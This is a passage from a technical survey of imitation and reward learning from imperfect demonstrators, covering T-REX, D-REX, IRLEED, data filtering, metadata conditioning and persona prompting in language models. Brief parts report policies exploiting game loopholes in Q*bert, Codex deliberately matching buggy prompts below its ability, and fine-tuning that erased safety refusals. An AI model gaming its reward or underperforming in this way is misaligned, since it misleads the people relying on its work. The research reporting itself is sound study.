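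Demonstrations from a single learner saved at different stages may also be unusually easy to learn from, since each comes from a more advanced version of the same player. Brown and colleagues ran a second test of T-REX on recordings of human novices in five games, again ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice in three games, scoring 20,000 to the novice's 4,210 in Video Pinball. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Both games require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives.

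T-REX can work even when the rankings contain many errors. When paid online workers compared videos of the computer player's games, their majority judgments agreed with the true scores on only 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games when trained on these judgments.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Many collections have no rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proposed D-REX, a method for generating them. D-REX trains a clone on the unranked demonstrations, then runs it with increasing noise by replacing more of its actions with random ones. For Atari games, the researchers used five noise levels, from 2 to 100 percent, and recorded 20 episodes at each. D-REX ranks the episodes with less noise above those with more, and passes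 this ranking to T-REX.

Behavior that disappears as noise increases probably helps with the task, while behavior that is equally common at all noise levels probably doesn't matter. This reasoning depends on the clone performing better than random play and getting worse as noise increases. In the researchers' tests, the clone's average score fell almost steadily as they added noise, but Pan and colleagues object that this may not hold in more complex tasks.

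The chess position from the earlier sections shows how the assumption can fail. A clone that always plays its most likely move blunders there and has an expected score of 0.10. A player who picks at random among the five moves has an expected score of 0.38, because only one of the five is the blunder. Noise improves play in this position, but D-REX would rank the noisier games lower. Over a whole game, random moves would usually do much more harm than good, so the overall ranking could still be right while the learned reward favors this blunder.

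D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although these results are also the best of three runs. It scored 77 percent higher than the best demonstration on Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, and about five times as high on HalfCheetah. On the Atari games other than Q*bert, the average improvement was 39 percent. This average includes Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average although the demonstrator had won by 3.7.

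### Separating bias from the common goal

Another way to use unranked demonstrations is to model the demonstrators' flaws. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, extends ILEED to demonstrators who are noisy and also consistently pursue a slightly wrong goal.

It assumes that all the demonstrators share a true reward function $r$, but that demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted version, $r + b_i$. For a single choice, the probability of each action is

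$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta_i\,[\,r(s,a) + b_i(s,a)\,]\big).$$

The bias $b_i$ describes what the demonstrator consistently gets wrong, and the precision $\beta_i$ describes how reliably he picks the action that looks best to him. When $\beta_i$ is zero, he chooses at random. In longer tasks, the bracketed term also includes the rewards he expects later. Training estimates $r$ jointly with every demonstrator's bias and precision, and more precise demonstrators have more influence on $r$.

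In one test on a small grid, simulated demonstrators visited one corner more often than its true reward justified. Standard IRL overestimated the corner's value, while IRLEED removed this bias. Across the grid tests, IRLEED's policies performed 30 percent better on average. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, policies trained on recordings of biased and imprecise demonstrators earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return with IRLEED and 0.84 times with ILEED. Beliaev and Pedarsani cannot guarantee that their method finds the true reward, because different combinations of reward and bias can explain the same behavior.

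*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general problem with choosing the reward that best explains the data. Such methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake. The paper proves that both this approach and ranking methods like T-REX can retain a fixed error in cases where its own method comes arbitrarily close to a correct reward.

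Their method starts with an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. It then keeps only the reward functions $r$ that satisfy

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under $r$. Adding another demonstrator who behaves exactly like an earlier one, with the same limit, eliminates no further reward functions. A majority therefore cannot outvote a minority simply by supplying more data. Several reward functions usually remain, and the method picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy.

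Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew the right action at one portal and acted as if the others did not exist, so 19 of the full 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal. They evaluated truly optimal behavior under the learned reward and measured how far its return fell short of the best possible, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits the most likely reward, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

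In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use only one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained with the new method ranked a correct series of tool calls above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the standard method.

These results depend on the limits $\epsilon_k$, which an engineer may not know. Setting a limit too tight can eliminate the true reward, and setting it too loose leaves many wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results.

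### When the controls limit the demonstrator

A skilled operator can also give poor demonstrations when the controls are limited. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The operator has to reach the target in a series of straight movements, although the arm could move along all its axes at once.

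The LfCD-GRIP method ignores the operator's actions and learns a measure of progress, proximity to the goal, from the states. A state $n$ steps before the end of a demonstration has a proximity of $\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1. The reward for a move is the increase in proximity. An earlier method that used this reward gave a proximity of 0 to states unlike those in the demonstrations, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts.

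LfCD-GRIP fills in these missing values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four moves later, 4 steps from the goal. The software labels the three states in between as 16, 12 and 8 steps away, so each move on the shortcut earns as much as four moves on the demonstrated path. The software fills in values only between states where the network's estimates are reliable. It judges reliability by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much the estimates vary.

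In a grid test, the demonstrator could move only horizontally or vertically, and it followed two edges to the opposite corner. The learner could also move diagonally, and LfCD-GRIP was the only method tested that found the diagonal shortcut. The benefit was smaller in a simulated maze, where LfCD-GRIP averaged 100 steps, compared with 113 for the earlier proximity method.

The researchers also trained a policy in simulation and used it to make a real WidowX arm pick up an object. The arm finished in 11 seconds, which they describe as ten times faster than behavior cloning. An earlier version of the paper reports 12 seconds for the new method and 100 for cloning, which is about eight times faster. Li and colleagues note that the method needs a clearly defined end state. It also assumes that the operator reaches the correct goal, so it can remove a detour but can't correct a demonstration that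 ends in the wrong place.

### Where the learned reward has no data

To outperform the demonstrators, a policy usually has to reach situations that they did not. The reward network's predictions there are extrapolations.

Suppose operators drive a delivery robot at speeds between 0.5 and 2 meters per second, and the faster trips rank higher. A reward network may learn that faster is always better. No demonstration shows that the load falls off above 3 meters per second, so a policy that maximizes the learned reward will drive too fast and drop the load. More trips at the original speeds would not correct the error.

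Something similar happened to T-REX in Pong. All 12 demonstrations were losses, so the network had no example of winning. According to Brown and colleagues, it learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. T-REX did worse in Hero, where it scored 0 after learning from a demonstration that scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, T-REX's policy covered a distance of 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration in the stronger of two sets.

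A high score does not prove that the reward network learned the goal. In Q*bert, the reward network extrapolated poorly, but T-REX still scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration had shown. D-REX's high score in the same game came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both policies earned real points, but in a task without a score, it would be hard to tell a useful discovery from a loophole.

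Brown, Goo and Niekum derived a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrators:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \Delta + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrators' average return. On the right, $\Delta$ measures how much the learned policy's behavior differs from optimal behavior, and $e$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The condition is easier to satisfy when the demonstrators are poor, because they leave more room for improvement.

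However, $e$ includes states the demonstrators never visited. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the reward is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere, the last term is 2. An error of 0.5 in a single unvisited state raises the term to 100. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, 100 is the highest possible return, so the guarantee cannot apply. The policy may still succeed, since it may never reach that state.

Training often leads the policy to states where the learned reward is wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from comparisons like those in T-REX. They found that optimizing a wrong reward drives the policy away from the training data, toward behavior with high predicted reward but low true reward. Irrelevant features, errors in the comparisons and missing information about the state can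 all make the problem worse.

### When a shared bias looks like the goal

IRLEED can separate the demonstrators' biases from their goal when the biases differ. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's simulations, the biases were random and independent, so they tended to cancel out, but a bias shared by every demonstrator would not.

Suppose five operators choose between route A, with a true reward of 1, and route B, with a true reward of 0. An outdated manual recommends B, so they all overvalue it by 2 and see its reward as 2. With a precision of 1, each takes route B 73 percent of the time. IRLEED can explain this in two ways:

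| Explanation | Reward of A | Reward of B | Each operator's bias toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| False | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both explanations predict the same choices, so more data cannot distinguish them. To avoid overfitting, the general version of IRLEED penalizes large individual biases, which favors the false explanation. A policy that maximizes the resulting reward takes route B every time, an error the demonstrators made often but not always.

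Kim and colleagues' method does not remove this ambiguity either. If a reward function makes the shared mistake optimal, demonstrators who make it have no shortfall, so the function satisfies even the strictest limit on shortfall. In the portal experiment, at least one of the 20 demonstrators knew the right action at each portal. Without such a demonstrator, the data would have contained no example of the right action at that portal.

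Rankings can expose a shared mistake only if some demonstrations avoid it or make it less often. T-REX's results on HalfCheetah suggest that otherwise the learned policy keeps the mistake. In the weakest set of demonstrations, the simulated body crawled, and the best attempt covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX's policy covered 46.9 but still crawled, while a policy trained on the true reward covered 199. D-REX may even reward a shared habit. Random actions disrupt habits as well as skills, so the habit is most common in the episodes with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest.

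LfCD-GRIP makes the opposite assumption, that detours result from the controls rather than the operator's intentions. If the operator in the grid test had followed the edges to avoid a wet floor in the middle, the recorded path would have been the same, and the learned policy would cut across the wet floor.

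## Language models trained on writing of mixed quality

A language model's demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each piece of a document from the text before it. This is behavior cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next piece as the action. Much of the training text comes from the internet. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code among the things a model learns to imitate from it.

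Few documents state how skilled their author is, but most contain clues. A model that uses these clues predicts the rest of the document better, whether or not the author is skilled.

### Inferring the author's skill

In the running chess example, 30 percent of the moves come from strong players, who find the best move 70 percent of the time and blunder 10 percent of the time. For weak players, the rates are 20 and 50 percent. Suppose a model reads the moves of one unknown player, and every position offers the same choice at the same rates. After moves $a_1,\dots,a_t$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the player is strong:

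$$\frac{P(\text{strong} \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)}{P(\text{weak} \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{strong}}(a_k)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}(a_k)}.$$

Each best move multiplies the odds by 3.5, and each blunder divides them by 5.

| Moves so far | Probability that the player is strong | Probability that the next move is best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 35% |
| One blunder | 8% | 24% |
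| Two blunders | 2% | 21% |
| One best move | 60% | 50% |
| Two best moves | 84% | 62% |
| One blunder, then two best moves | 51% | 46% |

Training encourages this inference because it improves prediction. A model that ignores the earlier moves can reach an average log-probability of −1.09 per move at best. A model given the player's group could reach −0.96, and a model that infers the group from a long record of earlier moves comes close to that value.

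Maia-2 receives a player's rating as an input, but a language model usually has to estimate the author's skill from the text. It then continues the text at that level, even if the user wants something better. Other traits carry over in the same way. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models continue a text with a consistent personality and political outlook without being asked to.

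### Player skill inside a chess-playing language model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for an estimate of player skill inside two small networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters. He trained them on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next character in the written record of each game. As with ChessFormer, the input contained neither the board nor the players' ratings.

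Karvonen then trained a probe to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using a network's internal activations between turns 25 and 35 of each game. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 88.6 percent on the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks with random weights were right about 70 percent of the time, so training accounts for roughly 20 percentage points. He left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are harder to tell apart. An earlier probe that estimated the exact rating was off by 150 rating points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

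A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the network's internal activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this "skill vector" to the activations during play, or subtracted it. The opponent was the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Each figure comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

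| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helped only slightly in games that began from the standard position. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above what the networks could achieve, so they had little to gain from imitating a stronger player.

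Twenty random opening moves look like the work of very poor players, and the probe classified 99.4 percent of games that began this way as low-skill. The larger network's score fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent on these games, and adding the vector raised it to 43.2 percent. At least part of the drop therefore came from how the network used its abilities rather than from a lack of ability. The rest may be due to the difficulty of strange positions, which the vector cannot remove.

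Karvonen tried several intervention strengths and layers and reports the best results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The probe also had only two labels, so it had to assign one of them even to a game unlike any human game. The recovery in playing strength is better evidence than the probe's 99.4 percent result.

### Bugs that follow bugs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a similar effect in Codex, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. When the prompt for a new programming task began with code examples that contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when the examples were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, which was wider for larger models.

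Codex wrote worse code with no examples than it did after good ones. This matches the chess calculation, in which one good move makes the next move more likely to be good.

The OpenAI researchers think unfamiliar prompts explain little of the result. A model may perform badly on any prompt unlike its training data, but GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and the researchers chose bugs that are common there, such as loops that run one step too far and single-character typos. They describe the result as a failure of alignment, because Codex could write better code and a user would have wanted it to.

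*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger drop from a harder test. Four models with between 350 million and 6 billion parameters had to finish a partly written program. The table gives the range of their success rates on two sets of problems:

| What the model received | HumanEval problems | FixEval problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct partial program | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
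| No partial program | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |
| Partial program with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |

This drop is weaker evidence than the Codex result that the models inferred that the code had a poor author. To pass, a model had to work around the bug, so even a well-written ordinary continuation would fail. The researchers conjecture that the models overlook small changes in the code and fall back on common patterns. If so, the models were continuing the code as if it were correct. In the Codex test, the new task was separate from the buggy examples, so the model could have solved it without repairing anything.

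### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model adds each piece of text it generates to its input. Its own mistakes then become evidence about the author, just as the mistakes in a user's prompt do.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a task that needs almost no skill. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main comparison, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

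To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what fraction were wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they were no less sensitive to errors in the history than smaller models.

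Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. A record full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum.

In the chess example, a perfect clone that samples its own moves still does as well over complete games as its demonstrators do on average, though some of its games become good throughout and others bad throughout. A language model's average quality falls below that of the authors it learned from only if it makes mistakes they would not have made, such as misreading a long list. It then continues the text as if a weaker author had made those mistakes, and so makes more of them.

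Removing old turns from the input improved one model's results, which fits this account, although the shorter text could also explain the improvement. Old turns could be removed because the task requires only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers was less successful. It helped one family of models in the early turns, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy later collapsed.

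Because adding numbers from a dictionary is unlike ordinary work, Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In these cases, the agent repeated or built on an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it can't find another approach.

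### Filtering the training text

The most direct remedy is to remove poor writing before pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes two common kinds of filter. One uses a simple statistical model to select documents that resemble a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The other scores documents by how well an existing language model predicts them.

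Suppose a filter keeps 90 percent of the strong players' games and 10 percent of the weak players' games. It discards 66 percent of all the games, and 79 percent of the remaining games come from strong players.

| Moves so far | Next move is best, all games | Next move is best, filtered games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 60% |
| One blunder | 24% | 42% |
| One best move | 50% | 67% |

Filtering changes the model's starting estimate, but the model still updates it. After one blunder, the filtered model plays the best move less often than the unfiltered model does after one good move. Only a perfect filter would remove this effect.

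A filter that measures resemblance to Wikipedia also selects for writing style. It could keep a false claim written like an encyclopedia entry and drop a correct answer in a badly spelled forum post. PUBC, which selected robot demonstrations by their resemblance to one expert's, has the same weakness.

Removing poor text also removes examples of how to deal with it. The researchers who tested models on partly written programs suspect that the models failed to work around bugs because high-quality code rarely contains such workarounds. If they are right, stricter filtering could make a model worse at helping a user whose code contains a mistake.

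### Marks for quality and source

Developers can label poor text instead of deleting it. The model then learns from all the text, and a user or developer can later prompt it with the label for good text. An early model of this type, CTRL (2019), was trained on documents that each began with a code for their source, and users could choose a code to steer what the model wrote.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training on marked data and then requesting a particular mark gives the same result as training only on the data with that mark. In the chess example, marking has the advantage that the model can still learn the rules and the less common positions from games a filter would discard.

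Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using quality scores during pretraining, including filtering. In the marking method, which they call *conditional training*, a separate program scored each sentence or line, and the researchers put a good or bad mark in front of it depending on whether the score reached a threshold. To generate text, they began with the good mark. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer account of the work, adds that they also prevented the model from producing the bad mark.

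Of the methods tested, conditional training gave the best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping the model's abilities. No other method did better on one without doing worse on the other. Marking the text during pretraining also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

The three kinds of unwanted text were offensive language, personal information and Python code that broke the language's style guide. A program can fairly easily detect each of these in a single line. None is a test of skill, since neatly formatted code can still give the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can separate marked kinds of text, but it doesn't show that asking for a good mark makes the model more accurate.

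*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested whether three kinds of mark on training documents speed up learning: the document's web address, a score for its educational quality, and labels for its topic and format. With web addresses, a model trained on 60 billion tokens (pieces of text) matched the benchmark results of one trained without marks on 100 billion. The quality scores and the topic and format labels made no noticeable difference.

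*Beyond URLs* (2025) explains at least part of this contrast. Fine-grained quality scores helped as much as web addresses, while coarse ones again had no noticeable effect. Combining fine-grained scores with web addresses brought no further gain. A web address may work well because it narrows down who wrote the text, much as demonstrators' names helped ILEED estimate their skill.

Marks can also make models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in an experiment with artificial languages. With longer prompts, models trained with marks inferred these properties about as well as ordinary models and did better on the tasks themselves. A model that can get the author's type from a mark is under less pressure during training to learn the other clues, so it has little information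 it can use when the mark is missing and the prompt is short.

### Telling the model that it is an expert

A user can try to indicate the level of skill they want by starting a prompt with a sentence such as "You are an expert in biology." If the model would otherwise infer too low a level, this might raise the model's estimate. But the sentence can help only if similar sentences came before expert writing in the training data, or if later training taught the model to respond to them.

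In an early test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) found that adding a role, or *persona*, did not improve the accuracy of four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. Choosing the best persona for each question in hindsight raised the score significantly, but that would happen even if personas changed answers at random, because each extra persona is another chance to be right. Attempts to predict the best persona in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

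*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine openly available models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. The best result was from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37 percent of the tasks when the persona had a focused specialty. With very narrow specialists, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of the tasks and improved on half as many.

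The same researchers varied the persona's education from "uneducated" to graduate level, which is similar to changing the rating in Maia-2. Each of the five steps raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. This is far less than the difference one would expect between people with these levels of education. The models therefore responded only weakly to the stated level of skill.

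Irrelevant details also affected the models' accuracy. Telling a model its name or favorite color lowered it on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. When an expert persona changes a score by a point or two, the cause may be the extra words rather than the expertise.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas lowered accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. They suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

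In a second test, Hu and colleagues had another language model score written answers out of 10. Expert personas raised the average score in five of eight categories, including gains of 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering. They lowered it by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues say the science persona added no knowledge but led to a structure that the judging model preferred. Scores from such judges can therefore rise when only the presentation of the answers has improved.

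A "safety monitor" persona had a clearer effect, raising the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. Refusal is a behavior, and an instruction can change behavior more easily than knowledge.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) still describes the findings on accuracy as mixed, but none of these tests found a large and reliable gain from calling the model an expert. Karvonen's chess results suggest a reason. His skill vector helped a great deal after random moves but very little in normal games, where the network already played near its limit. A model trained to answer questions well may likewise gain little from being called an expert. By this reasoning, the instruction should help more after a prompt full of errors, but the Codex researchers found that asking for correct code helped only a little in that case.

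### Fine-tuning on selected outputs

Developers can also change the model's default behavior by fine-tuning it on good examples. The Codex researchers proposed training on bug-free code but noted that most people find such code very hard to write. They suggested selecting it automatically, using formal analysis or other measures of quality. They also cited a 2021 study at Facebook, in which a code-completion system improved after training on suggestions that programmers had accepted.

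Training a model on its own successful answers is a form of success conditioning, so it makes some of the model's existing behavior more frequent. Which behavior depends on how success is judged. Selecting programs with a test suite favors those that pass the tests, while selecting suggestions that programmers accepted may favor code that looks right, whether or not it is.

Hu and colleagues built a method of this kind, called PRISM, to keep the benefits of expert personas without the loss of accuracy. The model writes questions for each of 12 personas, answers each question with and without the persona, and compares the two answers in both orders. PRISM then trains a small add-on to the network on the cases in which the persona helped. A switch learns when to use the add-on and otherwise leaves the original model unchanged.

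PRISM reportedly improved scores for human preference and safety while maintaining accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The switch is important to this result because it lets the original model handle questions that a persona would answer less well. PRISM therefore preserves the model's knowledge without adding to it. Because the model judges its own answers, a misconception that affects both the answer and the judgment can get through the selection.

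Fine-tuning can erase useful behavior that the selected examples leave out. Hu and colleagues tested two models that developers had fine-tuned on outputs, mostly about reasoning, code and science, from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The fine-tuned models refused none of the harmful requests in the safety tests, with or without a persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning data that lacked safety examples and so undid the earlier safety training.

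The same two models improved at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, and a matching expert helped no more than a random one. They probably improved because the longer prompt triggered the style of reasoning they had learned.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Imitation explains current models less completely than it explained Codex in 2021. Developers now train many language models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result whether or not it is a likely continuation of the text. In the chess example, a clone becomes less likely to play the best move after a blunder, whereas a reward for winning favors the best move no matter who seems to have made the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own attempts, so the model encounters its own mistakes and can be rewarded for correcting them.

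Sinha and colleagues found a difference of this kind in the Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, in "thinking" mode. In thinking mode, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Writing out the reasoning was not enough to produce this result, since errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of other models that the researchers prompted to reason step by step.

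The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way and direct the model toward completing the task. Or the models may be less affected because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record, so they work out each turn afresh. The second explanation fits the written reasoning, which did not refer back to earlier answers, and the finding that removing old turns helped a model that did not reason before answering.

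The result comes from one family of models and one artificial task, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning removes every effect of a poor context. It can reward only answers the model sometimes produces, and pretraining still largely determines which answers those are. Rewards are also easiest to give where a program can check the result, as in arithmetic or code. When writing an essay or giving advice, a model may still match the quality of the text it is given. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same errors in its history and the same earlier reasoning still visible to it.

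## Whether learning from the best demonstrators escapes the problem

An obvious response to uneven demonstrators is to copy only the good ones. Tesla did this when it began training its driving software on video from customers' cars. In a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), a member of the Tesla team is asked whether a system that imitates people would drive only as well as the average person. The team member says no, because the company uses only clips in which the driver handled the situation well.

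In the running chess example, copying only the strong players raises the clone's share of best moves from 35 to 70 percent and its expected score from 0.36 to 0.51. At low temperature the expected score rises much more, from 0.10 to 0.60, because the clone goes from always blundering to always playing the best move. Similarly, with real operators on robomimic's Square task, plain cloning succeeded far more often when trained on the better operators' demonstrations than on the worse operators'.

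Selection requires a lot of data and can reduce coverage. Tesla's network didn't work well until it had learned from at least a million clips. A filter that keeps one clip in ten would need ten million clips to yield that many. Tesla had almost two million cars collecting video, but few robotics laboratories have enough data to discard that much.

### Errors that the best demonstrators share

Choosing only the best demonstrators doesn't remove the errors they make. Researchers can measure these errors in Go, because professionals have recorded their games for decades and computer programs now play better than any professional.

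Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move ($W_{\text{AI}}$) and after the professional's ($W_{\text{human}}$). The quality of the professional's move is

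$$100\% - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}}).$$

If KataGo's move wins 55 percent of the time and the professional's wins 52 percent, the professional scores 97.

Quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo defeated a human world champion in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed. In a model that adjusts for who was playing, ordinary moves scored about 0.60 points higher afterward. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so gaining this much on every move would add roughly 18 percentage points to the chance of winning against an opponent who had not improved.

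The model adjusts for the player, so stronger young professionals entering the game don't easily explain the rise. The same people began to play better once they saw programs play differently. A policy cloned from the best professionals of 2015 would have copied their weaker moves, and adding games from the previous 65 years to its training data would not have corrected those moves.

This evidence for shared errors is indirect because Shin and colleagues measured the average quality of moves, not how often professionals chose the same inferior move. About 40 percent of the moves matched KataGo's choice, but many of the others may have been nearly as good. Practice with a strong program could also have reduced individual lapses.

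Their results on new moves are more direct evidence of shared habits. In each game, they identified the first move that made the sequence differ from every earlier recorded game. Before AlphaGo, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, so leaving the known sequences was usually a worse choice. Afterward, the difference was only 0.09 points, and players left the known sequences earlier.

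Memorizing the programs' openings could explain only part of the professionals' improvement, and even that part would mean the old openings contained shared mistakes. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games had diverged from every earlier recorded game by move 21. It also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The professionals' earlier weakness therefore probably lay in how they judged positions, as well as in particular openings.

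The quality of the first ten moves also seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have found better openings but abandoned them because they did not see their full value. If so, even the best players discarded good moves already in their own records.

The best reply is that demonstrators can improve. A clone of professionals from 2020 should inherit fewer of the old errors than a clone of professionals from 2015, and either would play far better than a clone of amateurs. But the professionals learned to correct those errors from programs that had trained largely by playing against themselves. In a field with no such program and no other reliable test, nobody would know which of the experts' habits to distrust.

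Selecting only the best demonstrators can also remove useful disagreement. A vote cancels errors only when the demonstrators make different ones, and strong players' errors may be more alike. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a diverse team of Go programs outperformed a uniform team whose members were individually stronger. An engineer who plans to sample at low temperature may therefore do better training on a varied group than on only the highest-rated demonstrators.

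### Choosing from noisy scores

An engineer cannot observe skill directly and has to select demonstrators by a score, such as a rating or the share of successful attempts. Some demonstrators score high because they are skilled, and others because they were lucky.

Suppose that people's skill and the error in measuring it are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. Measured scores, the sum of the two, then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200^2+200^2}$, or 283 points. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected demonstrators appear to be 496 points better than average.

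Half of the variation in scores is error, so half of the selected demonstrators' lead is luck. They are really 248 points above average. Selecting with a perfect measure would have produced a group 351 points above average.

Measuring each person several times and averaging the results reduces the error. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of skill, $\sigma_e$ that of a single measurement's error, and $n$ the number of measurements, then

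$$\text{true lead} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n} \times \text{apparent lead}.$$

| Measurements per demonstrator | Apparent lead of the top tenth | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 496 | 248 |
| 4 | 392 | 314 |
| 9 | 370 | 333 |
| 25 | 358 | 344 |
| Unlimited | 351 | 351 |

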